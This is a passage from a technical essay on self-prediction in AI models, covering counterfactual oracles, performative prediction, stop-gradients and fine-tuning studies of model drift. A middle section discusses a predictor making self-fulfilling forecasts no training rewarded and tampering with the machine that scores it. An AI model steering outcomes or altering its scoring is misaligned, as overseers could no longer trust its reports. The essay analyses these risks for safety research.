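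*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes avoiding this by confining erasures to the "planning world", the model of the world that the system uses to choose its answer. Nobody has to withhold a real answer, but the prediction is only as good as the system's model of what happens when nobody reads the prediction.

Scoring only unseen predictions usually has a much smaller drawback for self-prediction than for markets, because a developer can run the model again, whereas a market produces each price only once. Karvonen and colleagues use ten responses per question to measure behavior in their training data. At that rate, 1,000 questions require 10,000 hidden runs, or 10,000 hours of agent time if each run is an hour-long task. Every prediction remains available for use afterwards. The developer then needs the random draw mainly to make the training questions resemble those the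 model will meet in use.

Skipping the hidden runs and learning from episodes in which people read the predictions also has a drawback. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how well a model generalizes when its predictions affect the sample it learns from, the wider population or both. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the population, so a model can look accurate on its training data because its predictions influenced that data.

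### Predictions about a world where nobody reads them

A model trained on predictions that nobody saw learns to predict what happens when its prediction stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. Training on episodes where nobody saw the forecast brought the network's error on unpublished forecasts to zero, but its error on published ones stayed well above zero. For a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast, the trained network forecasts 6. If that forecast is published, the company earns 7.8, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

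Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers it a basic flaw that these predictions assume nobody will read them. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, the answer describes what would have happened had nobody read it, rather than what will happen.

Whether this matters depends on the use. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No prediction is a fixed point here. A predictor that maximizes its score reports exactly 70%, so the patients get no extra care and most of them die, but the prediction is off by only 20 percentage points. An oracle trained on hidden predictions would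 report 90%. The hospital would provide extra care, most of the patients would live, and the prediction would be badly wrong, which is what everyone wanted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about forecasts of future risks, which ought to prevent themselves. (The example also shows how much training data can cost, since every erased prediction leaves a patient without extra care.)

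Like the hospital, a safety team that wants to know whether a model would misuse a tool before deciding whether to provide it needs the hidden-run prediction. That prediction is less suitable when the model will read it. Suppose the earlier model, which answers "yes" with probability 0.3 + 0.5q after reading a prediction q, answers "yes" 40% of the time when it sees no prediction. Training on hidden runs teaches it to predict 0.4, but after reading that prediction it answers "yes" 50% of the time. The only prediction that would stay accurate after the model read it is still the fixed point, 0.6.

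Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a rule, so that it cannot choose among several self-consistent answers. The rule is simple if raising a prediction never lowers the outcome and a reader's reaction to a range always lies within their reactions to the individual values in it. The range then runs from the outcome with no prediction to the fixed point that someone would reach from there by repeatedly asking and updating. In the example, that is 40% to 60%. The range covers both the hidden and the visible case, but it is less precise than either number, and computing it requires estimating how the model reacts to predictions.

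### Other predictors

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people can read another's. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle learns from episodes in which its own answer is hidden but the other's is public.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.4 when nobody sees a prediction, but a probability of f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q when readers see an answer q from either oracle. Each oracle learns to predict f of the other's answer, so both settle at the fixed point, 0.6, as they would if neither company erased anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose first answer was erased, for much the same reason.

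If two companies each erase 10% of their answers independently, both answers are hidden in only 1% of episodes. A shared random draw would raise this to 10%, but the rival companies would have to agree on it. This is easier for a developer training one model to predict itself, because it controls all the predictions and can hide them together. It would also have to keep earlier published predictions about the model out of what the model reads.

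### Influence that training never rewarded

A capable predictor might infer from general knowledge that some predictions are self-fulfilling, and start making them even though no training episode rewarded this. Hudson lists this kind of generalization as one of four ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes without a gradient rewarding it. The others are search by the predictor for the answer with the best expected score, selection among competing models, and training methods that don't use gradients.

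Random erasure is a partial defense. The draw comes after the answer, so a model that predicts 0.6 when the hidden-run frequency is 0.4 has an expected Brier loss 0.04 higher in every scored episode than if it had predicted 0.4, and training pushes it back toward 0.4. The defense fails if the model can tell beforehand that people will read a particular answer, because that answer won't be scored and training won't correct it.

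A predictor might also tamper with the scoring. Dai at first argued that this can't happen if a simple program compares a stored prediction with an independent label, but reconsidered after an objection from Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher. The comparison runs on a physical machine, which a sufficiently capable system might be able to alter. Dai added that a model that minimizes its true error and one that minimizes its recorded error would behave identically in training as long as neither tampers, so training can't distinguish them. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimize for tampering, and that the worry is part of the wider problem of models acquiring objectives that their training didn't specify.

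Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take the separation further. They propose a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset. The consequences of its deployed predictions never feed back into the same training run, even for choosing among saved versions of the model. They argue that steering the world toward a particular harm would require many coordinated errors, and that few possible predictors make such errors. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and the other is the most that training can multiply that share. They don't prove that either number is small, but they give informal arguments that both are.

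These dangers seem far less likely than drift for a model that predicts its own short answers. Blandfort and Pawar observed drift in every model they fine-tuned.

### Making two predictors compete

Hudson proposes a way to remove the reward for influence without hiding any predictions. Two predictors answer the same question, and each receives its own score minus the other's:

R₁ = S(q₁, y) − S(q₂, y), and R₂ = −R₁.

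If both report honestly, an outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by bringing it about.

Hudson applies this to predictions that guide a choice between actions. Suppose one action leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. A single predictor is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the decision maker takes the better action and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely reports 20% for that action, the decision maker takes the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Hudson proves that with two competing predictors who know the true probabilities, and a suitable rule for combining their reports, honesty is an equilibrium and the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium.

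Hudson then tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker was more likely to take actions with better predicted results. In ordinary training, the gradient included the effect of a prediction on the decision. The resulting model was the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because its predictions steered the decision maker toward predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

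Two zero-sum versions avoided this. In one, the model competed against a copy of itself that made identical predictions and that the algorithm treated as a constant. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model. In both, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to influence the decision. Hudson compared the zero-sum methods with removing the gradient through the decision maker's choice (a stop-gradient on influence). Zero-sum training with two different predictions undid the learned influence faster than removing the gradient did. The dropout version also ended with higher accuracy and better results for the decision maker. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the gradient, as expected, since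 the two methods produce nearly the same updates.

The advantage therefore seems to come from the disagreement between the predictions. Hudson tentatively suggests that when the predictions differ, the more accurate predictor gains if the decision maker takes the disputed action, which helps training escape a state where the model avoids that action. A stop-gradient removes the reward for influence but does not push training in the other direction. If a developer adds one to a model that has already learned to make itself predictable, the habit may fade slowly.

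In self-prediction, two predictions of the same run would earn opposite scores. If training applied both scores to the behavior, they would cancel and leave no incentive to change it, though drift would remain. Hudson's networks predicted the consequences of someone else's choices, so the experiments don't show whether competition would help a model that predicts its own choices.

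## Small networks that simplify themselves when gradients reach the target

Hudson's toy predictors could change an outcome only by influencing someone else's decision. A network that predicts its own internal workings can change them directly, unless the training algorithm blocks the gradient that runs through them. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues left that gradient in place in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024).

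They trained small classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories, and gave each one a second task. It had to predict its own activations, the numbers that the units in one of its inner ("hidden") layers produce for the current input. The final layer outputs both the category and the predicted activations, and the loss combines the two errors:

L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · ‖â − a‖²

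Here L_c is the classification loss, a is the list of n activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and ‖â − a‖² is the sum of the squared differences. The factors w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. The activations serve as the target behavior. The network's weights determine both â and a, and Premakumar and colleagues note that the optimizer is not biased in advance toward changing one over the other.

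| Task | Network | Predicted activations | Values of w_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | Hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, plus a hidden layer of 2,000 units | That hidden layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| IMDB (positive and negative movie reviews) | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 units | Hidden layer | 100, 500 |

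The team trained ten networks in each setting and compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same design. They removed the self-prediction outputs so that all the networks had the same structure, then measured complexity in two ways. The first measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. If most of these weights are near zero, the layer in effect ignores many of its inputs. The second was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. It is low when many small changes to the weights would leave the classification loss almost the same.

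Self-prediction lowered both the RLCT and the spread of the weights on all three tasks. The RLCT kept falling as w_s rose, except in a few networks that failed to learn their main task. The spread also tended to fall with w_s on MNIST and IMDB but showed no steady trend on CIFAR-10. An effect that grows with w_s is good evidence that self-prediction caused the simplification. However, the RLCT is hard to estimate, and the team chose the estimator's settings partly by judging curves by eye.

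Most of the networks classified about as well as before, and those trained on IMDB did slightly better. Accuracy broke down only in the MNIST networks with 64 or 128 hidden units at w_s = 20 and 50. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-prediction was weighted too heavily in these networks. Dividing by n may have contributed, since at the same w_s each activation's error counts eight times as much in a layer of 64 units as in one of 512.

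As their title suggests, Premakumar and colleagues regard the simplification as a benefit. It is useful to a developer who doesn't need to preserve the original network and wants one that does its task with fewer effective parameters, which may help it generalize, or one that other agents can easily predict. But a developer who wants to know how an existing network works gets a description of a simpler replacement. The network could also lose distinctions that matter only for rare inputs, with little change in its average accuracy.

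### The missing control

These networks could easily have predicted themselves without changing, because the final layer receives the activations, a, as its input and could copy them. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post by members of the team, writes the prediction as Wa + b. If W is the identity matrix and b is zero, the prediction is perfect and the loss does not push a to change. The team found that W moved toward the identity matrix during training but did not reach it.

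In the meantime, training can also change the activation being predicted. Suppose the model predicts a single activation a as wa, so that the loss is (wa − a)², or (w − 1)²a². If a = 2 and w = 0.5, the prediction is 1 and the loss is 1. The derivative with respect to w is −4, so training raises w toward 1, as intended. The derivative with respect to a is 2(w − 1)²a = 1, so training also shrinks the activation. If a reaches zero, the prediction is perfect for any w and therefore uninformative.

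With a stop-gradient on the target, the derivative with respect to a becomes 2w(w − 1)a = −1. Training then raises a, because the prediction is too low and increasing a raises it. The stop-gradient removes the incentive to shrink the activation, but the activation still changes because the prediction depends on it. Preventing this would take a second stop-gradient, on the input to the predictor.

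A commenter on the post suggested that the networks' activations might mostly be shrinking. A network could always predict zero while training pushed its activations toward zero, which would amount to an ordinary penalty on large activations. The team replied that the dynamics are more complex and promised to run the comparison with such a penalty. The published measures don't settle the question. If the activations had only shrunk, the classification weights would have had to grow to give equally confident answers, but their spread narrowed instead. However, smaller activations also slow the growth of those weights.

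Premakumar and colleagues did not train a version with a stop-gradient on the target, and no later study seems to have done so. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the simplification was rewarded by the loss and how much was a side effect of learning a second task with the same weights.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested whether networks that predict themselves become easier for other networks to read. Their image classifiers used attention, a mechanism that sets how strongly each part of an image affects the result, and some also learned to predict their own attention. Other networks then had to distinguish real records of this attention from scrambled ones. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, when neither network had learned to predict its own attention.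 Accuracy rose to 71% when only the observed network had learned this, and to 81% when both had.

This fits the idea that self-prediction makes a network more predictable to others, but some of the gain may come from an extra component in the self-predicting networks. That component set some attention scores to zero, and the records included those zeros.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) uses a target that a network can't copy from a hidden layer. The system disables or replaces parts of itself, measures the effect on its performance, and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. As the number of experiments on pairs of parts rose from 4 to 56, the average error in predicting the effects of untried changes fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

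### Removing a stop-gradient

Researchers in representation learning have often made the comparison that is missing here. They train networks to turn images or other data into useful internal descriptions without labels. In two such methods, BYOL and SimSiam, an encoder processes two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and a small predictor is trained to compute one encoding from the other. If the encoder gives the same output for every image, which researchers call collapse, the prediction is perfect but the encoding is useless.

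Both methods block the gradient through the encoding that serves as the target. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) report in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* that removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor makes both methods collapse. For a linear model, they prove under some technical assumptions that removing the stop-gradient drives the encoder's weights to zero.

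A version with single numbers shows why. Let the encoder multiply its input by w and the predictor multiply the result by v. Suppose the two versions of an image, x₁ and x₂, each have an average square of 1, and their product averages 0.8. The expected loss is

½E[(vwx₁ − wx₂)²] = ½w²(v² − 1.6v + 1).

The expression in parentheses is positive for every v, so shrinking w always reduces the loss. With a stop-gradient on the target wx₂, gradient descent instead changes w at the rate −v(v − 0.8)w.

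| Predictor (v) | Rate of change of w without stop-gradient | Rate of change of w with stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.45w | +0.15w |
| 0.8 (most accurate) | −0.36w | 0 |
| 1 (same as no predictor) | −0.40w | −0.20w |

The stop-gradient leaves the encoder unchanged when the predictor is as accurate as possible, but it doesn't prevent the encoder from shrinking to zero when v is fixed at 1.

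Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general form of the result in the middle row. They study agents that predict their own internal representation of the next situation. If the predictor is always the best one for the current representation, and a stop-gradient keeps gradients from reaching the target, the representation can rotate but can't collapse. In simulations of 100 randomly generated environments, two parts of the representation that began unrelated grew more alike when the researchers either removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

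In practice, the predictor only has to learn much faster than the representation. Similarly, in the drift formula for self-prediction, the push on the behavior is proportional to the prediction error, so a model whose predictions stay accurate as its behavior changes should drift less.

A stop-gradient also changes what a developer can learn from the loss. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that, with a squared-error loss, training with a stop-gradient does not in general minimize any smooth function. In the example, the updates use v(v − 0.8)w as the slope in w and w²(v − 0.8) as the slope in v. If both were slopes of one smooth function, differentiating the first by v and the second by w would give the same result. The results are (2v − 0.8)w and (2v − 1.6)w, so no such function exists.

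Even so, Ponce and colleagues prove that the procedure generally avoids collapse if it converges. The same holds when the target comes from a moving average of the encoder's past weights, which is like a snapshot updated slightly at every step. They also show, without the assumptions in the earlier proof, that ordinary training of linear models with neither safeguard always collapses.

However, this holds only if training converges. In the video experiments, neither procedure converged within 300,000 steps, and the accuracy of the stop-gradient version rose and later fell. In 10,000 simulations of a very simple linear model, 18% of runs with a stop-gradient and 7.2% of those with a moving average still ended at zero.

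Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two of the same datasets as Premakumar and colleagues, but replaced the fixed category labels with labels that training could move. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy on the training data rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept shrinking because the labels were moving closer together. On MNIST, they also trained a version with a stop-gradient, which kept its high accuracy but had a higher loss. The comparison uses single runs of 200 passes through the data, and they warn that rare collapses remain possible. In their theory, collapse comes from the examples that a network can't classify consistently, because if a network fits every example, moving the labels together doesn't lower its loss.

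Blocking the gradient may not be enough if the target still follows the model. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) describes a model of brain recordings that had to predict the output of a moving-average copy of part of itself. No gradient reached the copy, yet its outputs for different inputs became indistinguishable, and the validation loss had not moved after twenty hours. The collapse went away when the developers switched to a frozen target based on the frequencies in the recorded signal, which can't drift along with the model.

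### Language models that predict their own hidden states

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) come closest to running the missing control in a language model. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict their own next hidden state from the current one and the next token (a word or part of a word). In one experiment, they removed the stop-gradient on the target from an eight-layer model trained on simple stories. The self-prediction losses improved by about 0.02, but the hidden states did not become more useful for predicting later words. The version with all its stop-gradients did best on that test. They also found the stop-gradient essential for high accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle and a path-finding task.

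An open gradient path should produce this pattern, in which the model predicts itself slightly better without learning anything more useful. The model did not collapse, probably because it also had to predict real text, which it could not do with a constant hidden state.

*NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to models with up to 9 billion parameters. The last layer predicts how an early layer will represent the next token, with a stop-gradient on that target. The hidden states became more varied than under ordinary training, and the largest model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by 5.7 percentage points. Self-prediction therefore doesn't have to simplify a network. The stop-gradient may not be why this result differs from Premakumar and colleagues' result, though, because the two studies also used different targets and measured different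 things.

### From activations to choices

All of these networks predict internal activations, and a network can often shrink or merge activations without changing its answers. But making its choices more predictable would change what users see. Other training objectives may penalize that change where it lowers quality, but less so when several answers are equally good.

The gradient also reaches activations more easily than choices. Activations vary smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training passes a gradient through them unless the developer blocks it. No gradient passes through a sampled answer such as "yes" unless the developer uses the answer's probability or reinforcement learning.

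## Fine-tuning on a frozen copy's behavior

A developer can keep the score from reaching a model's choices by recording those choices before training begins. Binder and colleagues worked out a recipe for this, which Blandfort and Pawar later adopted for some of their experiments:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save its answer. Asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, the model answers "Togo".
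2. Extract a property of the answer, such as its second character, "o". This is the label.
3. Write a question that quotes the prompt as a hypothetical and asks for that property.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the label when it receives the question.

The question asks for a property of the model's answer because the model could reproduce the whole answer by ignoring the hypothetical and responding to the prompt inside it. The model also has to reply without writing out reasoning, since it could otherwise write "Togo" first and read off the second letter.

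Binder and colleagues used six datasets for training and six others for testing. The training data included country sequences, unfinished Wikipedia sentences and choices about making money. The test data included animal sequences, unfinished stories and choices between short-term and long-term gains. After one pass of training on about 30,000 examples, accuracy on the test datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

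Part of this gain comes from the models answering more often. Before training, they refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and refusals counted as errors, which capped their accuracy at about 50% however well they could predict their own behavior. The gains also varied by question. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting the second character of its answer rose from 19.0% to 49.8%, but its accuracy on the third word rose only from 7.4% to 8.8%.

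### Why fixed labels remove the incentive

The labels are stored in a file, so the gradient has no behavior term, as with any snapshot. If the model starts answering "Cuba" to the original prompt, the label is still "o" and the loss doesn't change.

The incentive to make behavior easier to predict can return if the developer trains several versions of the model and keeps the one that best predicts its own current behavior, as in population-based training.

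The way the developer records the answers also matters. Binder and colleagues sampled at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always gives its most likely answer. Suppose that at ordinary settings a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and predicts this correctly, so p and q are both 0.6. The label recorded at temperature 0 is simply "yes", or 1. The drift formula from the section on the mathematics contains the error p − q, which would be zero here. With the label 1 in place of p, the error is 0.4, and each step changes the behavior by about

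Δp ≈ 2η(1 − 0.6)(∇q · ∇p) = 0.8η(∇q · ∇p).

If the dot product is positive, p rises with q. A model that usually answers "no" would drift toward "no" for the same reason. (The formula is for the Brier score, but the usual fine-tuning loss pushes in the same direction.) Labels of this kind could make behavior more uniform even though nothing rewards uniformity. Labels sampled at the model's ordinary settings avoid this because they average 0.6.

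Neither study measured this effect separately, but some evidence suggests that at least the predictions did not become all-or-nothing. Binder and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts 20 times each at temperature 1 and compared the frequencies in the model's predictions with those in its behavior. For the second character of Llama's answers, the average difference fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after training. This is surprising, since the labels didn't show how likely the other answers were. But on questions about Llama's ethical choices, the difference went from 24.8 points to 25.3.

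### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

A model can learn from a record of another model's behavior. To test whether being the recorded model helps, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same kind of record and compared the two.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
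| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one of them being more capable overall. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Telling GPT-4o that it was predicting another model raised its accuracy on GPT-4's behavior only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 scored 48.6% on itself. For GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

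The comparison gave the outside model a slight advantage. Fine-tuning had already shifted the self-predicting model's behavior, so Binder and colleagues trained the outside model on the behavior after that shift. The self-predicting model had learned from outdated labels but was still more accurate.

*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post by Binder, Chua and colleagues, interprets this as privileged access. Commenters suspected that training merely teaches a model to treat the hypothetical as a rephrased question, a dispute covered in the later discussion of outside predictors. Under either mechanism, the model works out its prediction by internally answering the prompt with its current weights, so its prediction should change when its behavior drifts. A model that had memorized its old labels would keep repeating them.

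### Changing the behavior after training

Binder and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the self-predicting GPT-4o a second time, on 1,000 answers that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This second training set contained no hypothetical questions. They then asked GPT-4o to predict its own behavior on new prompts where that behavior had changed. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

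The shift was clearest for GPT-4o's ethical choices. These questions have only two possible answers, so on prompts where the behavior changed, every prediction had to match either the old choice or the new one. GPT-4o predicted the new one 76% of the time. Overall, GPT-4 predicted its new behavior 33.6% of the time and its old behavior 12.2% of the time.

Llama's predictions matched its changed behavior less reliably. Overall, they matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior (30.4% against 19.5%), but when asked whether its answer would be among certain options, Llama predicted its old behavior 69.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues also describe the results for GPT-3.5 as weaker. Their GPT-3.5 chart can't be right, because the percentages for the two possible answers to the same question add up to 158, and they are identical to the model's scores before and after self-prediction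 training in another chart.

These results suggest that predictions can follow a modest change in behavior without new labels, but they may not stay accurate after a large one. When Binder and colleagues used more than 1,000 answers to change the behavior, the models lost their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing some self-prediction examples into the second fine-tune reduced this loss, but the team left them out of the published experiment to keep the setup simple. A developer who mixed them in would have to decide which version of the model the labels should describe, because the change in behavior would make some of the old labels wrong.

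### Signs of drift in the first fine-tune

The first fine-tune, which used only hypothetical questions, had also changed the model's behavior. Binder and colleagues mention this mainly to explain their choice of labels for the second model, but they also compared every model's predictions with every other model's behavior. Their results show how well each self-trained model predicted its own behavior and that of the untrained copy that supplied its labels.

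| Self-trained model | Match with the untrained copy | Match with its own current behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 49% |

Training rewarded the models only for predicting the behavior of a frozen, untrained copy, yet three of the four ended up describing their own current behavior more accurately than the copy's. This could be because their predictions depend on their current weights, or because their behavior became easier to predict.

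Binder and colleagues raise the second possibility, which they call mode collapse. This is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to give the same few answers more often. To check for it, they discarded some test examples so that behavior was equally varied before and after training. In the experiment with Claude's answers, GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behavior 36.3% of the time and its old behavior 21.3% of the time, almost the same as without this adjustment. They do not show the equivalent figures for the first fine-tune.

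### Labels for single answers and for tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar focused their fine-tuning experiments on drift. They also asked about tendencies rather than properties of a single response, such as the second letter of an answer to one prompt. Developers often want to know about a tendency, such as how often a model agrees with its users.

For the tendency, Blandfort and Pawar chose what they call the acquiescence gap, which they measured using a large set of yes/no questions that Anthropic had written with the help of models. Answering "yes" expresses a certain trait on some of these questions, and answering "no" expresses it on others. If a model expresses the trait on 70% of the questions where that means saying "yes", but on only 50% of those where it means saying "no", its gap is 20 percentage points, which reflects a general readiness to say "yes". They picked this quantity because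 different models' gaps have little in common, even though the models tend to agree with the same statements. A model therefore can't predict its gap well from general knowledge of AI assistants.

They made three training sets from each model's recorded behavior:

- The rate set shows the model several example questions on one topic, without naming the topic, and asks how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The label is the measured rate, for example 83.
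- The deviation set (they call it the residual corpus) uses the same kind of examples but asks how many more or fewer times the model would say "yes" than a typical language model. A label of −17 means that it did so 17 percentage points less often than the average of other models.
- The property set contains 30,000 questions about single responses, following Binder and colleagues.

A model could do fairly well on the rate set by learning how language models usually answer. The labels in the deviation set leave out whatever the models have in common.

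All three sets used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. These additional weights are also active when the model answers ordinary prompts, so training them can still change its behavior.

### How far the behavior moved

Blandfort and Pawar write one round of training as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behavior(M)).

M₀ is the original model, and M is the model whose behavior supplies the labels. In the first round, M is M₀, and fine-tuning produces G(M₀). A second round would record the behavior of G(M₀) and use it to fine-tune M₀ again from the start. The process would reach a fixed point if the fine-tuned model behaved like the model that supplied its labels.

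They ran one round on each of four models and then measured the behavior again. The table gives results for 40 question categories absent from training. Drift is the size of the change in the model's own gap. The other columns are correlations, and measurement noise would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.98.

| Model | Drift | Trained model against its old behavior (the labels) | Trained model against its new behavior | Untrained model against its own behavior |
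|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | 0.713 | 0.719 | −0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.762 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.736 | 0.934 | 0.463 |

Every model learned to predict its gap much better, but the gap also changed in every model, by about 27 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in Gemma.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that scoring a model against labels from its behavior before training overstates its self-knowledge, and that the trained Llama partly describes its old behavior. The results support the first claim only for Qwen, which scores 0.949 against its old behavior and 0.851 against its new behavior. Llama's predictions match its new behavior considerably better than the old labels it was trained on, so scoring it only against those labels would underestimate its self-knowledge. For Gemma and DeepSeek,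 the two scores are almost the same.

They also write that models which drift less come closer to their training target. DeepSeek is an exception, since it drifted least and fits its target worst. Across all four models, though, more drift went with a larger gap between the model's two scores. The gap was 0.006 for DeepSeek, 0.007 for Gemma, 0.098 for Qwen and 0.198 for Llama. Drift therefore indicates how much the choice of labels matters, but not which score will be higher.

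The Llama figures are somewhat less certain because Blandfort and Pawar remeasured the model's behavior on a subsample of 100 items. They point out that noisy measurements tend to lower a correlation, so 0.934 is probably an underestimate. The same noise would tend to increase the measured drift. If there were 100 items per category, divided equally between the two kinds of question, the standard error of each gap would be at most 10 percentage points. Noise of that size could explain some, but not most, of the 27-point change.

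Llama's predictions may fit behavior it never had labels for because it bases them on its current tendencies, as GPT-4o seemed to after its second fine-tune. Another possibility is that learning to state a rate shifted the behavior toward that rate, since both depend on the same weights. Either would bring predictions and behavior close together, so one round of training can't distinguish them. An experiment like the one with Claude's answers could, because it changes the behavior without training the predictions.

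Correlation also can't detect drift that is the same size in every category. If training had raised Llama's gap by 27 percentage points in every category, its predictions would have correlated equally with the old and new behavior. The actual correlations, 0.736 and 0.934, differ because the categories moved by different amounts. To detect uniform drift, a developer has to compare the rates themselves.

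Blandfort and Pawar stopped after one round, so it is unknown whether the behavior would settle over further rounds, as the convergence theory allows under some conditions. A second round would give a first estimate. If the behavior moved half as far as in the first round, that would suggest convergence, while a larger move would be a sign that it might not converge.

### Separating self-knowledge from typical behavior

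Even when predictions are scored against the model's current behavior, the score can rise because the model has become more typical, as Llama did after learning to predict its single responses. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar use the average behavior of other models as a baseline prediction and subtract the baseline's improvement from the improvement in the model's own predictions.

The rate set gave these results on DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias in decisions:

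| Model | Gain of the model's own predictions | Gain of the other models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |

Llama's own predictions improved by 0.218, but a predictor that had no information about Llama also improved by 0.126. The gain specific to Llama was therefore 0.218 − 0.126 = 0.092, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from Llama becoming more typical.

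Because the labels were fixed, this shift is drift rather than gaming. DeepSeek's behavior instead became less typical, which would be odd if training had rewarded typical behavior.

Subtraction is a rough control, because correlations don't add up and subtracting a negative number raises the result. DeepSeek's own predictions improved by only 0.040, so most of its 0.135 comes from its becoming less typical. Blandfort and Pawar recognize this problem for Llama, which became much less typical after training on the deviation set (its correlation with the other models' average fell from 0.70 to 0.53), and they call the resulting difference uninterpretable. Elsewhere in the study, they calculate how well a model's predictions match its behavior after accounting for the other models' average, which would suit the fine-tuned models better than subtraction.

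There is also reason to put little weight on the Llama and Qwen rows. In a fuller table of the same fine-tunes, Blandfort and Pawar omit DiscrimEval for both models because the measured behavior was too unreliable to score. Gemma and DeepSeek passed that filter. Gemma's result is the most convincing, and it grew to 0.403 with the deviation set. DeepSeek's difference with the deviation set was −0.042.

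Comparing a model's answers with other models' average can show only whether it has become more predictable by becoming more like them. A model that began answering "yes" to everything would be very easy to predict, but the average could become a worse predictor of its answers if other models didn't do the same. A developer should therefore also check how varied the model's answers are, as Binder and colleagues did when they adjusted for mode collapse.

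The cross-comparisons by Binder and colleagues allow a crude version of the same control. GPT-4o's predictions matched its trained behavior 10 percentage points better than its untrained behavior. Three other models were trained to predict only themselves, so they had not learned from GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4's predictions matched GPT-4o's untrained behavior 32% of the time and its trained behavior 36% of the time. The match rose from 26% to 30% for GPT-3.5 and fell from 29% to 27% for Llama. GPT-4o may have become somewhat easier to predict in general, but probably not by enough to explain all 10 points.

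### What the training does not teach

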